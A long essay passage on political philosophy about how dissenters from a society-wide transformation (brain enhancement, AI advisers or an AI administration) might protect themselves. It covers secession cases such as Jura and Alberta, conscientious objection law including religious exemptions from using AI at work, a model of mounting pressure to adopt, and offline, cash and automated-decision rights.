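A single vote for the whole region would have left 48% of voters on the losing side. Dividing the region by district reduced this to 30%. In 1975 the four other districts chose to stay in Bern, and eight communes in one of them then voted to join the new canton. Roggenburg, a German-speaking village in the north, chose Bern. Swiss voters approved the canton of Jura in 1978, and it was established the next year.

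After further votes, the Laufen district, which no longer bordered the rest of Bern, moved to the canton of Basel-Landschaft in 1994, and Vellerat, a village with fewer than a hundred people, joined Jura in 1996. In 2017 the town of Moutier voted by a margin of 137 to join Jura, but Bernese authorities annulled the result because of improper campaigning by the town's officials and doubts about whether some voters lived there. Moutier voted to join again in 2021, by 2,114 to 1,740, and became part of Jura on 1 January 2026.

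Secession has a recursion problem, because every new border creates a new minority that can make the same argument for leaving as the group that just left. Quebec faced a version of this problem in 1995. Six days before the province's referendum on independence, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote, and 96% refused to let the province take them and their land out of Canada.

Each time an area moves because most of its voters want to, fewer people end up in a canton they didn't want, but the gains get smaller. If the 1974 votes reflect what people wanted, the district border reduced that number by about 15,700 compared with no new canton. Moutier's transfer took more than eight years from the first vote and reduced it by 374. The 1,740 who lost now live in a canton they voted against. In principle the process could continue street by street until everyone was satisfied, but a street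 can't run a court or a hospital, which is why Wellman insists on connected territory.

Webb disagrees with people who treat the recursion problem as a reason to allow no secession at all. If a group X wants to leave and may later refuse to let a smaller group, Y, leave in turn, he argues that blocking X and Y together would inflict a certain injustice now to prevent a possible one later. This is a good reply if most of Y wants to go along at first, but it is weaker if Y has opposed the move from the beginning, as the Cree did.

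New minorities also face the danger of population transfer, which Switzerland's new minorities avoided. Lister argues that any theory of secession must deal with people in the seceding territory who oppose it, and that some leading theories would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, even though their proponents would never support them. The people of Moutier could cross a cantonal border every day and remained Swiss citizens. Those on the losing side in the 2 million's new state would face a national border and a very different system of government on the other side.

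In version C, a supporter of the AI administration whom the border placed in the new democracy could campaign for such an administration there, or move to the old country if it would take her back. A dissenter left in the old country, however, could not vote the administration out. This is a reason to favour the dissenters where the border is in doubt, but not to ignore the supporters, who may lose a government they think will save lives. Dual citizenship and help with moving costs would protect some people on both sides.

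### Alberta and dissenters who live among the majority

On 19 October 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta voted on whether to take a first step toward secession. In May, a court had struck down a separatist petition over a lack of consultation with Indigenous peoples, whose treaty rights separation would affect. Premier Danielle Smith then put a more cautious question on the ballot, which let Albertans choose between remaining in Canada and having their government begin the legal process for a binding referendum on leaving. As ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) notes, this wasn't a direct vote on independence, so leaving would have required at least one more yes vote.

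Three quarters of voters chose to remain in Canada. Turnout was 70.4%, the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975 (Farrell, 2026, *Final numbers in*). Smith said separation was a dead issue while she was premier, according to the Calgary Journal's *Alberta’s Smith vows separation dead issue as long as she is premier* (2026). At her party's convention in late November, supporters of staying in Canada won all eight contested seats on its board. But Le (2026), in *Federalists sweep UCP board elections as Smith faces resistance*, reports that some of the audience booed her call for unity and that some separatists were talking of voting for independents. Separatists can keep campaigning because a vote to remain doesn't prevent Alberta from leaving later.

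The Alberta separatists are a minority about the same size as the 2 million, and the district results show how little secession can do for people who live among their opponents. Of the 520,233 people who voted to start the process, 96% lived in districts where most voters wanted to remain. Only two of the province's 87 districts had a majority for starting it, each about 51%, and they don't share a border. If everyone who voted to start the process wanted independence, and those two districts had left on their own, they would have taken out 19,215 people who wanted to go and 18,629 who didn't.

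If the 2 million dissenters were spread evenly across their country, they would make up 20% of every town and could not win a vote anywhere. If 1.2 million of them lived in one region with 800,000 supporters of the transformation, the region could vote to leave by 60% to 40%. Secession would let those 1.2 million avoid the transformation, but it would leave the other 800,000 dissenters behind and put the region's 800,000 supporters in a state they didn't want. The number of people living under an outcome they opposed would fall only from 2 million to 1.6 million.

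Scattered dissenters could try to gather in one region before seceding. In the United States, the Free State Project persuaded 20,000 libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire, but far fewer have moved. Existing residents would also have reason to object to newcomers who came to outvote them. Scattered dissenters may therefore need protection that doesn't depend on where they live.

### Dividing what the country owns

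Even a friendly separation means dividing public property and debt. When Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, federal buildings and land mostly went to the republic where they were located. The two governments divided most other federal assets two to one, roughly in line with their populations. A dispute over some of the gold lasted until 2000.

Whether assets are divided by location or population could matter far more for the 2 million. Suppose the country has spent 500 billion on AI data centres, all outside the dissenters' region, and owes 300 billion. The dissenters may not want the data centres, but their taxes helped pay for them. If each side keeps the assets on its land but they divide the debt by population, a new state with a fifth of the people gets none of the data centres and owes 60 billion. If they also divide the value of the data centres by population, the new state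 is owed 100 billion and ends up 40 billion ahead.

The majority could have a similar complaint. Critics of choice theories worry that rich regions will leave to avoid supporting poor ones. Wellman would treat this like a divorce, in which the richer spouse may leave but may have to keep paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a court can make a former spouse pay, but nobody can reliably make an independent state pay. Both sides should therefore transfer as much as possible on the day of separation, so that little depends on later promises.

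### A new state that may be too weak

Montenegro has little more than 600,000 people, and in 2017 it joined NATO, whose members promise to defend one another. A state of dissenters would need allies too, and it might have trouble finding any if other countries had made the same transformation.

The dissenters' state could also find its position getting worse over time. In version A, it would have 8 million enhanced neighbours whose scientists and soldiers might become more capable every year, and a border wouldn't stop them from competing for its trade. In version C, its neighbour would be a state that voters couldn't stop from going to war. The dissenters' state might therefore be able to govern itself at first, as Wellman's test requires, but no longer be able to thirty years later.

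Secession would be most practical before the transformation, when the two sides are still about equally capable per person and an elected parliament can still sign a treaty. But under the remedial theory, the dissenters' case for secession is weakest then, because it is hardest to show that anyone has wronged them. If they wait until they have clearly suffered an injustice, they may be unable to leave or to survive alone. Anyone who accepts the remedial theory therefore has a strong reason to count a definite, scheduled and permanent loss of rights as an injustice from the day it becomes law.

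### Leaving is also hard to undo

People who object to permanent changes should be uneasy about secession, because a new state can rejoin the old one only if both agree. The dissenters' children might want to go back and be turned away. The region should therefore have to show steady support for leaving, for example by voting yes twice, a year apart.

A dissenting group could also start with self-government and decide on independence later. The 2001 peace agreement between Papua New Guinea and the island region of Bougainville gave Bougainville its own government and provided for a referendum ten to fifteen years after that government's election. In the 2019 vote, nearly 98% chose independence. The result wasn't binding, so the two governments then had to negotiate what to do. If a vote is delayed, both sides need to agree in advance on what happens if independence wins.

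For version C, the country could let the dissenters' region keep its own elected assembly, courts, police and tax office for fifteen years while the AI administration governed everywhere else. People in the region could watch how it worked before they voted on whether to join it, stay autonomous or leave. The other 8 million people would get most of what they wanted immediately, and the region would still have human judges who could help if they ever needed to rebuild their own courts. But the administration would have to leave the region alone for all fifteen years, and if the region gave up its police or its power to tax during that time, it would lack much of what it needed to become independent.

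## Conscientious objection as a way to stay and refuse to take part

Dissenters who live scattered among supporters can't secede, and many can't afford to emigrate, but they can still ask the majority to excuse them from taking part. Conscientious objection is a refusal, on moral or religious grounds, to do something the law or an employer requires. The objector wants an exemption for herself and leaves the rule in place for others.

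Conscientious objection differs from civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls defined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. A pacifist who tells the draft board that he can't kill is a conscientious objector. If he blocks the road to the barracks so that the country will end conscription, he is practising civil disobedience. If he had a veto, his refusal alone would end conscription for everyone.

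An objection can work like a veto when nobody else can do the job. If the only pharmacist in a remote village won't sell contraceptives, nobody can buy them there.

### Why a majority might excuse people

One argument for exemptions appeals to integrity. Most people see a difference between living with a wrong and committing it. A pacifist may put up with a country that fights wars, but he would see himself as a murderer if he fired the rifle himself. This argument depends on how deeply someone holds a conviction, not on whether it is true. A clerk who won't serve customers of another race may be as sincere as the pacifist, so whether integrity justifies an exemption must also depend on how much the exemption burdens others.

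Another argument is that exemptions treat people's convictions equally. Majorities tend to write rules that fit their own habits. Where businesses usually close on Sunday, most Christians rarely have to ask for time off to worship, but Jews and Seventh-day Adventists have to ask for Saturday. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political theorist Brian Barry replied that a rule with a good reason should usually apply to everyone, and that a rule without one should be abolished. His reply works well for petty dress codes but less well for conscription, because an army may need most young men without needing every one.

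Exemptions can also reduce conflict between the state and dissenters. Britain had about 16,000 conscientious objectors in the First World War and imprisoned roughly 6,000 of them, which cost money and produced few soldiers. But this argument favours people willing to go to prison, since it gives the state no reason to excuse a timid dissenter with the same beliefs.

### How objectors to military service won the right

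Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most countries, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion but doesn't mention military service. Another article refers to countries "where conscientious objection is recognized", which suggests that countries need not recognise it. In 1985 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, rejected a Finnish objector's complaint partly for that reason. It changed its view in 1993, reasoning that a duty to use lethal force can seriously conflict with a person's conscience.

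The European Court of Human Rights made the same change in *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011). Vahan Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused to join the Armenian army but offered to do civilian service, which Armenia didn't have. A court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and a higher court increased the sentence to 30 months after the prosecutor appealed. The European Court decided by 16 votes to 1 that Armenia had violated his freedom of conscience. The right covers "religious or other beliefs" if they conflict seriously and insurmountably with army service. Nearly every other European country with conscription already offered an alternative, which made it hard for Armenia to argue that an army needs to jail objectors.

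South Korea had a stronger argument, because it faces a hostile army across its northern border. It had imprisoned about 19,000 objectors since the 1950s, nearly all of them Jehovah's Witnesses, in recent decades usually for 18 months. In June 2018 its Constitutional Court ruled the conscription law unconstitutional because it offered no civilian service. The judges thought objectors were too few to weaken the country's defences. Since 2020, objectors have done civilian service by living and working in prisons for 36 months, which is twice as long as an army conscript serves and twice the usual prison sentence objectors used to receive.

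### What objectors owe in return

States that excuse conscientious objectors from the army usually check that they are sincere and require them to do other work. Both requirements are meant to keep out people who simply don't want to serve, so a state that relaxes one tends to tighten the other. In 1977 West Germany let men refuse military service by sending a postcard. Applications jumped, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down the next year. From 1984 most applicants only had to explain their objection in writing. But their civilian service lasted a third longer than military service, and willingness to serve the extra months became the main evidence of sincerity.

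Civilian service also makes exemption fairer to conscripts, who give up more than a year of their lives and have reason to resent a neighbour who gives up nothing. But if civilian service is much harsher than the army, the state is punishing objectors for their beliefs. Courts and monitoring bodies have disagreed about how much longer than military service it may last.

| Country and period | Military service | Civilian service | Decision |
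|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, from 1984 | 15 months | 20 months | The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1985 |
| France, 1990s | 12 months | 24 months | The UN Human Rights Committee found discrimination in 1999 |
| Armenia, before its 2013 reform | 24 months | 42 months | The European Court found a violation in 2017, partly because the army supervised the work |
| South Korea, from 2020 | 18 months | 36 months | The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2024, by 5 votes to 4 |

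France had defended the double length of alternative service as a test of sincerity. The Committee replied that a difference in length needs a reason connected to the service itself, such as special training. This seems the better rule. A sincere pacifist will serve 36 months because he has no acceptable alternative, so he bears the full burden of a term meant to deter insincere applicants.

### When a refusal exposes other people to disease

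The phrase "conscientious objector" became common in English for parents who refused vaccination before people used it much for soldiers. Britain had made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and magistrates could fine parents repeatedly over the same child. After years of protest, Parliament added a conscience clause in 1898 that exempted parents who satisfied magistrates that they honestly believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates granted more than 200,000 exemptions by the end of that year. Some magistrates bullied applicants or turned them away, so in 1907 Parliament replaced the hearing with a simple declaration.

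The European Court took a stricter approach in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021). Czech authorities had fined Pavel Vavřička about €110 for not having his two children vaccinated, and had kept other families' unvaccinated children out of nursery school. The Court held by 16 votes to 1 that this did not violate the families' right to private life. It also found that Vavřička's critical opinion of vaccination lacked the seriousness and coherence that *Bayatyan* had required of a belief.

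Both kinds of refusal leave a burden for other people. If a pacifist refuses to serve, the army can draft somebody else, and the pacifist can work in a hospital. But hospital work by an unvaccinated child's parents doesn't stop measles from spreading. Nobody can take the child's place either, because stopping measles takes immunity in about 95% of people, and some of the remaining 5% are babies or patients who can't have the vaccine. The two lines of cases therefore fit the principle that a state should excuse a refusal if others can do the task and the objector can contribute in another way, but may attach consequences to a refusal that itself endangers people.

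The principle doesn't fit every detail of Vavřička's case. One of the vaccines he refused was against tetanus, which doesn't pass from person to person, so refusing it endangered only his own children. The penalty was also modest, since the authorities fined him once and didn't vaccinate anyone by force.

### Refusing to use AI at work

Employees have begun to ask for exemptions from using AI on similar grounds. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, made her request in April 2026. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, she argued that using AI conflicted with her faith's emphasis on the inherent worth of every person, and also raised ethical and environmental concerns. Her employer, a large tech-entertainment company, granted the request in May. Gizmodo's *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* reports that she now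 writes and reviews her code by hand.

Later that month, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter of church teaching. In it he called a slower adoption of AI "an exercise of responsible care for the human family". He didn't tell Catholics to refuse AI, and the Catholic scholar Michael Naughton thinks it's probably a mistake to read his remarks as permission to refuse it at work. But American law protects an employee's individual beliefs even when their church doesn't share them.

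It isn't clear how many people have followed Maus. *Pope's Warning Raises Prospect Of AI, Faith Friction At Work* (Cullen, 2026) quotes one employers' lawyer whose clients were already receiving requests in religious terms, and two other lawyers who had seen none. A fourth expected such claims to "fail miserably" because he saw no legitimate connection between AI and religion.

The requests rely on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires an employer to accommodate an employee's religious practice unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, took a job delivering mail in 2012, when the job generally involved no Sunday work. The Postal Service later agreed to deliver Amazon parcels on Sundays. Groff moved to a rural station with seven employees, but Sunday deliveries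 began there too, and he resigned in 2019 after being disciplined repeatedly for refusing to work on Sundays.

Many lower courts had let employers refuse any accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. The justices unanimously rejected that test. An employer must now show "substantial increased costs" for its particular business, and must consider other solutions before it refuses. Inconvenience to co-workers counts only if it affects the business, and their dislike of religion doesn't count. The justices left the lower courts to apply the new test to Groff's case.

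In an earlier case, an employer lost after refusing to excuse a worker from using a machine. A coal miner named Butcher believed that a hand scanner for recording working hours would give him the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. As Kaufman & Canoles' *Mark of the Beast at Work* recounts, his employer told him that the mark belonged on the right hand or forehead, so he could safely scan his left. It had already let workers with injured hands type their numbers on a keypad. Butcher retired instead of using the scanner, and won $586,860 at trial. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in *EEOC v. Consol Energy, Inc* (2017). Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict* explains that the jury didn't have to interpret the Bible, only to decide whether the company could have accommodated him. That was easy to decide because other workers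 were already using the keypad. A company that excuses some staff from an AI tool because it doesn't work with their screen readers would similarly struggle to argue that excusing an objector is a hardship.

The best-known exemption since June 2026 went to David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky. He is a humanist who believes that handing decisions to AI weakens people's ability to reason and take responsibility. Nobody had required him to use AI, but he wanted an exemption before anyone did. Osmonbekov (2026), in *As bosses push workers to use AI*, reports that the university met him and his lawyer to discuss whether his views were sincere, and granted the request on 25 September. Durman said he was "not trying to affect other people's work", which distinguishes an objector from a protester.

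His exemption from using AI covers only his own work. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit material through websites that run on it (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*).

Three years earlier, the same university had successfully defended its refusal to exempt Laurie DeVore, who objected to both Covid vaccination and testing. She suggested working remotely or having the university hire another person. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky found in *DeVore v. University of Kentucky Board of Trustees* (2023) that her objection wasn't religious and that the university couldn't have accommodated it anyway. Durman's refusal, by contrast, exposes nobody to infection, and he can do the same tasks by another method.

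No court seems to have ruled on an objection to AI yet. Nugent points out in *The right to not use AI at work* (2026) that neither Maus's nor Durman's exemption is a precedent, because both employers agreed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, doesn't appear to have issued guidance on AI objections. Employers still have to work from the EEOC's *Compliance Manual on Religious Discrimination* (2021), which carries a notice that *Groff* overrides anything in the manual that conflicts with it.

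Law360's *EEOC Making Good On Promise To Combat Religious Bias* reports that the EEOC filed about 50% more new religious discrimination suits in the 2026 fiscal year. In September the agency settled with the manufacturer Generac, which had denied an employee's religious request about pronouns without fully discussing it with him. An employer that rejected an employee's religious objection to AI without discussing it could face the same charge.

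### People whose reasons are not religious

Legal protection for secular objectors has grown considerably. During the Vietnam War, US draft law excused only people whose objection to war came from "religious training and belief". In *United States v. Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court interpreted those words to include moral convictions that occupy the same place in a person's life as belief in God does in the lives of others. Title VII similarly covers beliefs about right and wrong that a person holds "with the strength of traditional religious views", according to training slides from Auburn University (2025).

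Durman, a humanist for 30 years, met this test. A colleague who shared his worry about handing over human judgement but described it as a political view about technology companies would probably get no accommodation, because Title VII does not cover political views, economic views or personal preferences. Timing also matters. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* advises that employers should normally presume sincerity, but may have grounds to ask questions if someone first complains about the effort of learning a tool and mentions religion only after it becomes compulsory.

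The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argued in *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2012) that there is no good moral reason to single out religious conscience. He concluded that states should generally refuse exemptions that shift burdens onto others, whoever asks for them. One could instead accept his premise but extend exemptions to everyone with a deep and steady conviction. That would suit the 2 million dissenters better, since many of their objections to version C, the AI administration, are political.

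Employees without religious grounds for objecting have some protection if they act together. Stinson's *AI and the Workplace* notes that American labour law may cover employees who jointly discuss or raise concerns about AI, and some unions have negotiated contracts that require bargaining over its use. This protects employees who speak up but doesn't excuse them from using the tool.

### When using AI becomes the job

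An objector's exemption from using AI can lose its legal protection even if her beliefs and work stay the same. Suppose an administrator edits ten grant applications a week by hand. If colleagues with AI each edit twelve, the employer loses two a week by exempting her. If better tools later let them edit forty, it loses thirty, and it would need four people working by hand to match one colleague with AI. Under *Groff*, a court could reasonably find the first loss bearable and the second substantial.

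Cullen notes that the EEOC's guidance counts reduced productivity as a possible hardship. Employment lawyers expect what counts as a reasonable accommodation to change. One says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that an accommodation could be reasonable today but not in a year for the same employer. The University of Kentucky has already said it may review accommodations as technology and jobs change. Osmonbekov cites a Gallup poll in which 52% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year by May 2026, up from 21% in 2023.

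Employers have some ways to reduce the conflict. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* suggests letting the objector work manually or giving a few AI-dependent tasks to someone else, and notes that a narrow request may be easier to grant than a broad one. In HR Brew's *After Pope Leo XVI weighed in on AI*, the lawyer Jonathan Segal recommends a trial period or a move to a role where AI is optional. But he doesn't think employers have to accept lower productivity, and he expects some jobs to become unsuitable for objectors.

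A conscript is in a better position, because the state that excuses him also creates civilian work for him. A private firm may have no job left that people do by hand. Paying objectors for what they produce would keep more of them employed, but on the figures above, the administrator would eventually earn a quarter of her colleagues' wages. That pay gap would deter people from objecting more than 18 extra months of service would, even though hardly anyone would set it as a punishment.

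### If one person in five refuses

Most exemptions began when few people wanted them. South Korea's judges relied on the small number of objectors, and in Global News' *After Pope slams AI, can employees request religious AI exemptions at work?* (2026), a Canadian lawyer said an employer would find it hard to refuse a lone objector among 50 employees. Suppose each exemption creates two hours of extra work a week, shared equally among the employees who don't object. One objector in 50 would add about two and a half minutes to each colleague's week, while ten would add half an hour for each of the other 40. Under a test based on the burden on others, a conviction can therefore lose its protection because too many people share it.

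A rule can still work when 20% of people refuse if it needs no more than 80% to take part. An army that needs half of each year's young men can excuse a fifth of them, but one that needs 90% can't. Measles vaccination would also fail, because it needs more than 80% of people to take part. Refusal reached this level under Britain's smallpox vaccination law, with parents claiming exemption for more than a fifth of newborns within a few years of the 1907 reform. Compulsion lost most of its force and formally ended in 1948. Smallpox still stopped circulating in Britain in the 1930s, while the exemption was in place, largely because health officers isolated patients and vaccinated the people around them.

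Mass refusal can become useful. By the 2000s, tens of thousands of young German men a year were choosing civilian service instead of military service, and hospitals and care homes depended on them. When Germany suspended conscription in 2011, one worry was who would replace the objectors.

Individual sincerity hearings would be hard to keep at this scale. Giving each of the 2 million dissenters a 30-minute hearing would occupy about 670 panels for a year, if each panel sat for 1,500 hours. The country would probably do what West Germany did and accept a written statement and some substitute duty. This is workable if the duty is moderate, and it spares people from proving their sincerity to strangers.

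### Refusing an enhancement

In version A, people need an exemption only if the country makes the brain enhancement compulsory. A sincerity test would then be inappropriate, because someone who refuses surgery, unlike a pacifist, doesn't have to give a reason.

Supporters might still ask her for a substitute duty, arguing that enhanced people produce more and pay more tax. But failing to produce a benefit is different from causing harm. If people owed society the most productive brain that surgery could give them, they would also owe it evening classes and a second job. A substitute duty would be easier to defend if the 8 million had taken on a burden that dissenters escaped, such as extra emergency shifts that only enhanced people could work. Dissenters could then take over some of their ordinary shifts. Contributing hours would be fairer than contributing money, since a poor dissenter has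 as many hours as a rich one.

*Vavřička* offers only weak support for fining people who refuse the operation, unless an unenhanced brain endangers others in the way an infection does. Suppose enhanced air traffic controllers made half as many mistakes. The country could protect passengers by reserving that job for them and moving the others to different work, without operating on anyone who refused. Reserving a few jobs would be no more punitive than requiring pilots to pass an eyesight test. If most well-paid jobs were reserved, the burden would be far heavier than any in the military cases, because it would never end, whereas an objector in South Korea finishes after 36 months. The operation also changes a person's mind permanently, so the state would need a stronger reason to press people into it than it needs for a routine vaccine.

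In version B, dissenters could ask for work and schooling without the AI advisers, much as Durman did. In version C, conscientious objection could help a court clerk who refused to enforce the administration's rulings, since another clerk could enforce them. It couldn't exempt her from the rulings themselves, and she would have to ask the administration itself for the exemption.

A right to refuse the enhancement would also have to be more secure than Durman's exemption. If the university withdraws his, he can use AI for a month and look for another job if he dislikes it. Someone who loses an exemption from compulsory surgery loses it for good, because the surgery can't be undone. If there were a 5% chance each year that officials would withdraw the exemption, the chance of losing it within twenty years would be 64%. The country should therefore not subject the exemption to periodic review,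 and should require at least as large a majority to repeal it as for any other permanent change.

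## Changes that reach people who refuse them

Even an exemption that no official could withdraw would protect only a dissenter's own brain. Her job, the services she depends on and the society around her would still change as 8 million other people adopted the enhancement. A formal opt-out can fail because refusers have to compete with adopters, because the old service closes, or because the change alters an environment that everyone shares.

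### Competing with people who have adopted

In the early 2000s, a US Air Force consent form stated that taking dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, on long missions was voluntary for pilots. It also warned that a commander could find pilots unfit to fly if they refused the drug.

Civilian workers could come under pressure to accept enhancement without anyone ordering it. If enhanced applicants learn faster, employers will tend to hire them, and an unenhanced worker who asks for a raise will be easier to replace. Parents may feel the pressure early. In 2008 the journal *Nature* ran an informal poll of 1,400 people, mostly its readers, about drugs that improve concentration. Most thought healthy children should not have free access to the drugs, but a third said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if others at school took them.

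Refusing to use a technology doesn't protect anyone from having to compete with it. Kane mentions Californian rideshare drivers who have begun to organise against self-driving cars. A driver who never rides in one can still lose fares to them, so the drivers want regulation as well.

Other people's adoption can also help refusers. If enhanced scientists cure a disease, unenhanced patients benefit too. The harm is greatest where people compete for a fixed number of places. Suppose a university has 1,000 places and the procedure raises applicants' scores by the same amount. If every applicant has it, the same 1,000 people get in as before, but an applicant who refuses may lose a place they would otherwise have won.

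### When the old service closes

A service with fixed costs becomes more expensive per user as fewer people use it. Suppose offices staffed by humans cost 400 million a year to keep open, however many people come. That is 40 per person if all 10 million adults use them, 200 if only the 2 million dissenters do, and about 840 if the number falls to 476,000. A provider could close the offices for ordinary budget reasons, without wanting to force anyone onto the new system.

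The European Union wants all key public services online by 2030. Kużelewska, Tomaszuk and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Citizenship and the Right Not to Use the Internet*, warn that a right to use the internet can turn into an obligation once no effective offline alternative exists.

### How 2 million refusers become half a million

The cost of refusing the enhancement can grow as people give in. In a simple model with invented figures, refusing costs a person 45% of her income multiplied by the share of adults who have had the enhancement. This covers lower wages, fewer job openings and more expensive services.

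The 2 million dissenters are firm. Each would give up at least 20% of her income to keep her brain as it is. The most determined would give up 50%, and the others' limits are spread evenly between these figures. Every year, each dissenter compares the current cost with her own limit and has the procedure if the cost is higher. So:

cost of refusing = 45% × share enhanced

number still refusing = 2 million × (50% − cost) / 30%

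| Year | Share enhanced at the start | Cost of refusing | Still refusing at the end | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 36.0% of income | 933,000 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 40.8% | 613,000 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 42.2% | 517,000 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 42.7% | 489,000 | 4.9% |
| Eventually | 95.2% | 42.9% | 476,000 | 4.8% |

More than 1.5 million firm refusers have the procedure, although nobody has threatened them. If the cost of refusing had stayed at 36%, 933,000 would have held out. But 457,000 give in because dissenters who gave in earlier made refusing more expensive.

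The outcome depends heavily on the maximum cost of refusing. If that maximum were 25% of income, refusing would cost 20% when 8 million people were enhanced, and no dissenter would give in. A community that trades mostly within itself, as the Amish partly do, might keep the cost that low, but dissenters scattered among the majority probably could not.

### Changed minds or pressure

A government that described this as a fall in opposition from 20% to 5% would be wrong in the model, because every dissenter's values stay the same throughout. In a real country, some dissenters would also change their minds after seeing enhanced friends do well, and adoption figures alone would not distinguish them from those who gave in.

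An experiment about social media, with real money at stake, suggests how to tell the two apart. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much the students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participating students at their university to leave together.

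TikTok users wanted $59 on average to leave the app while others stayed, which suggests they valued it. But they would have paid $28 on average for everyone to leave, themselves included. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. Many kept using it because they feared missing out. The researchers call this a product market trap. They found no such trap for map apps, so the result doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of technology or from how they asked the questions.

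The study covered students and a four-week break, which is very different from brain surgery. But a country could use the same method to ask enhanced people whether they would want to be the only one without the procedure, and whether they would prefer that nobody had it. Someone who answers no to the first and yes to the second probably gave in to pressure. The country could also compare dissenters of working age with retired ones, who don't compete for jobs. If those of working age adopt far more often, competition is a likely reason. Neither method would work well in version B, where the AI advisers could change people's answers.

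Nozick would reply that this kind of pressure wrongs nobody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and agree on how attractive each person is. The most attractive man and woman choose each other, then the next two, until the last man and woman can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thinks their choice is still voluntary, because everyone else acted within their rights. On this view, a dissenter who undergoes the procedure to keep her job chooses it freely.

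The argument shows that no individual supporter has coerced her. But it doesn't make her adoption evidence that she approves of the change, so a government shouldn't count her as a convert. The case also differs from the marriages because the country can decide what people lose by refusing. It writes employment law, funds public services and could have acted before the first appointment.

### Geneva's right to an offline life

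Some governments have tried to keep refusal practical by guaranteeing an alternative. In June 2023, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to their constitution. Under the Grand Conseil de Genève's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022), this includes protection against misuse of personal data and a right to an offline life. Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* explains that Geneva's state services can therefore never become entirely digital. The amendment won more than 90% of the vote, as did a similar measure in Neuchâtel in November 2024.

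Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline, so the vote may have changed little in practice. In 2025, people filed 85% of tax and debt-enforcement procedures online, according to the État de Genève's *Bilan de l'offre de cyberadministration*, but they could still use the counter or the post. A survey of 483 people at the main counters found that 58% had also used the online services, 19% never had and 23% didn't know about them. Many of those who had not used them said that coming in person was simpler or that they preferred it. Few people came to the counters because they rejected technology on principle, but those who did benefit from the others' visits, because a counter that many people use is harder to close.

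Zurich's voters rejected a stronger version on 30 November 2025. It would have let people obtain state services offline without disadvantage and given them a right not to be judged by a machine. The University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025) records that 74.61% voted against it and 55.63% against a milder alternative from the cantonal parliament. Opponents thought the initiative would restrict lawmakers and officials too much, and the cantonal authorities had warned about the cost of running parallel services. Voters may support a right to refuse more readily when it mostly confirms what the state already does.

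These rights also apply mainly against the state. A bank in Geneva can close its last branch, even though the government there can't close its last tax counter. Kużelewska and colleagues would extend the guarantee to essential private services such as banking and healthcare, with no extra fees or delays for people who stay offline. They accept that critics have a point about cost and about where such a right would end, since someone might also refuse electricity, so they want the right to be limited and proportionate.

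### Keeping cash usable

Cash is useful only if people can get it and shops accept it, so other people's switch to cards can make it useless to someone who never switched. Bloomberg's *Switzerland Is About to Put Cash in Its Constitution, Polls Show* (2026) reports that debit cards overtook cash as the most common means of payment in Switzerland in 2024. On 8 March 2026, 73.39% of Swiss voters approved a government proposal to guarantee the supply of cash in the constitution. Le News' *Swiss voters reject plan to cut broadcasting fee and back individual taxation* (2026) reports that a rival initiative, which would also have required banks to keep cash easily accessible, won 45.61%. The approved text doesn't oblige shops to take cash, so people who have cash could still be unable to spend it.

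In June 2026, the European Parliament's economic committee backed a regulation that would bar businesses from refusing euro cash, with some exceptions. Eunews reports that member states' governments also want a duty to monitor cash acceptance, ensure access to cash throughout each country and correct problems. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants binding indicators and supports letting consumers take joint legal action against a company that repeatedly refuses cash. Without such enforcement, a customer would have to sue individually over a small purchase.

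### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human review and contest the result.

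Good figures on how many people use Article 22 are hard to find, but some have used it in court. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed several drivers by automated means, with little more than symbolic human involvement. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, a bank could have avoided Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score implied.

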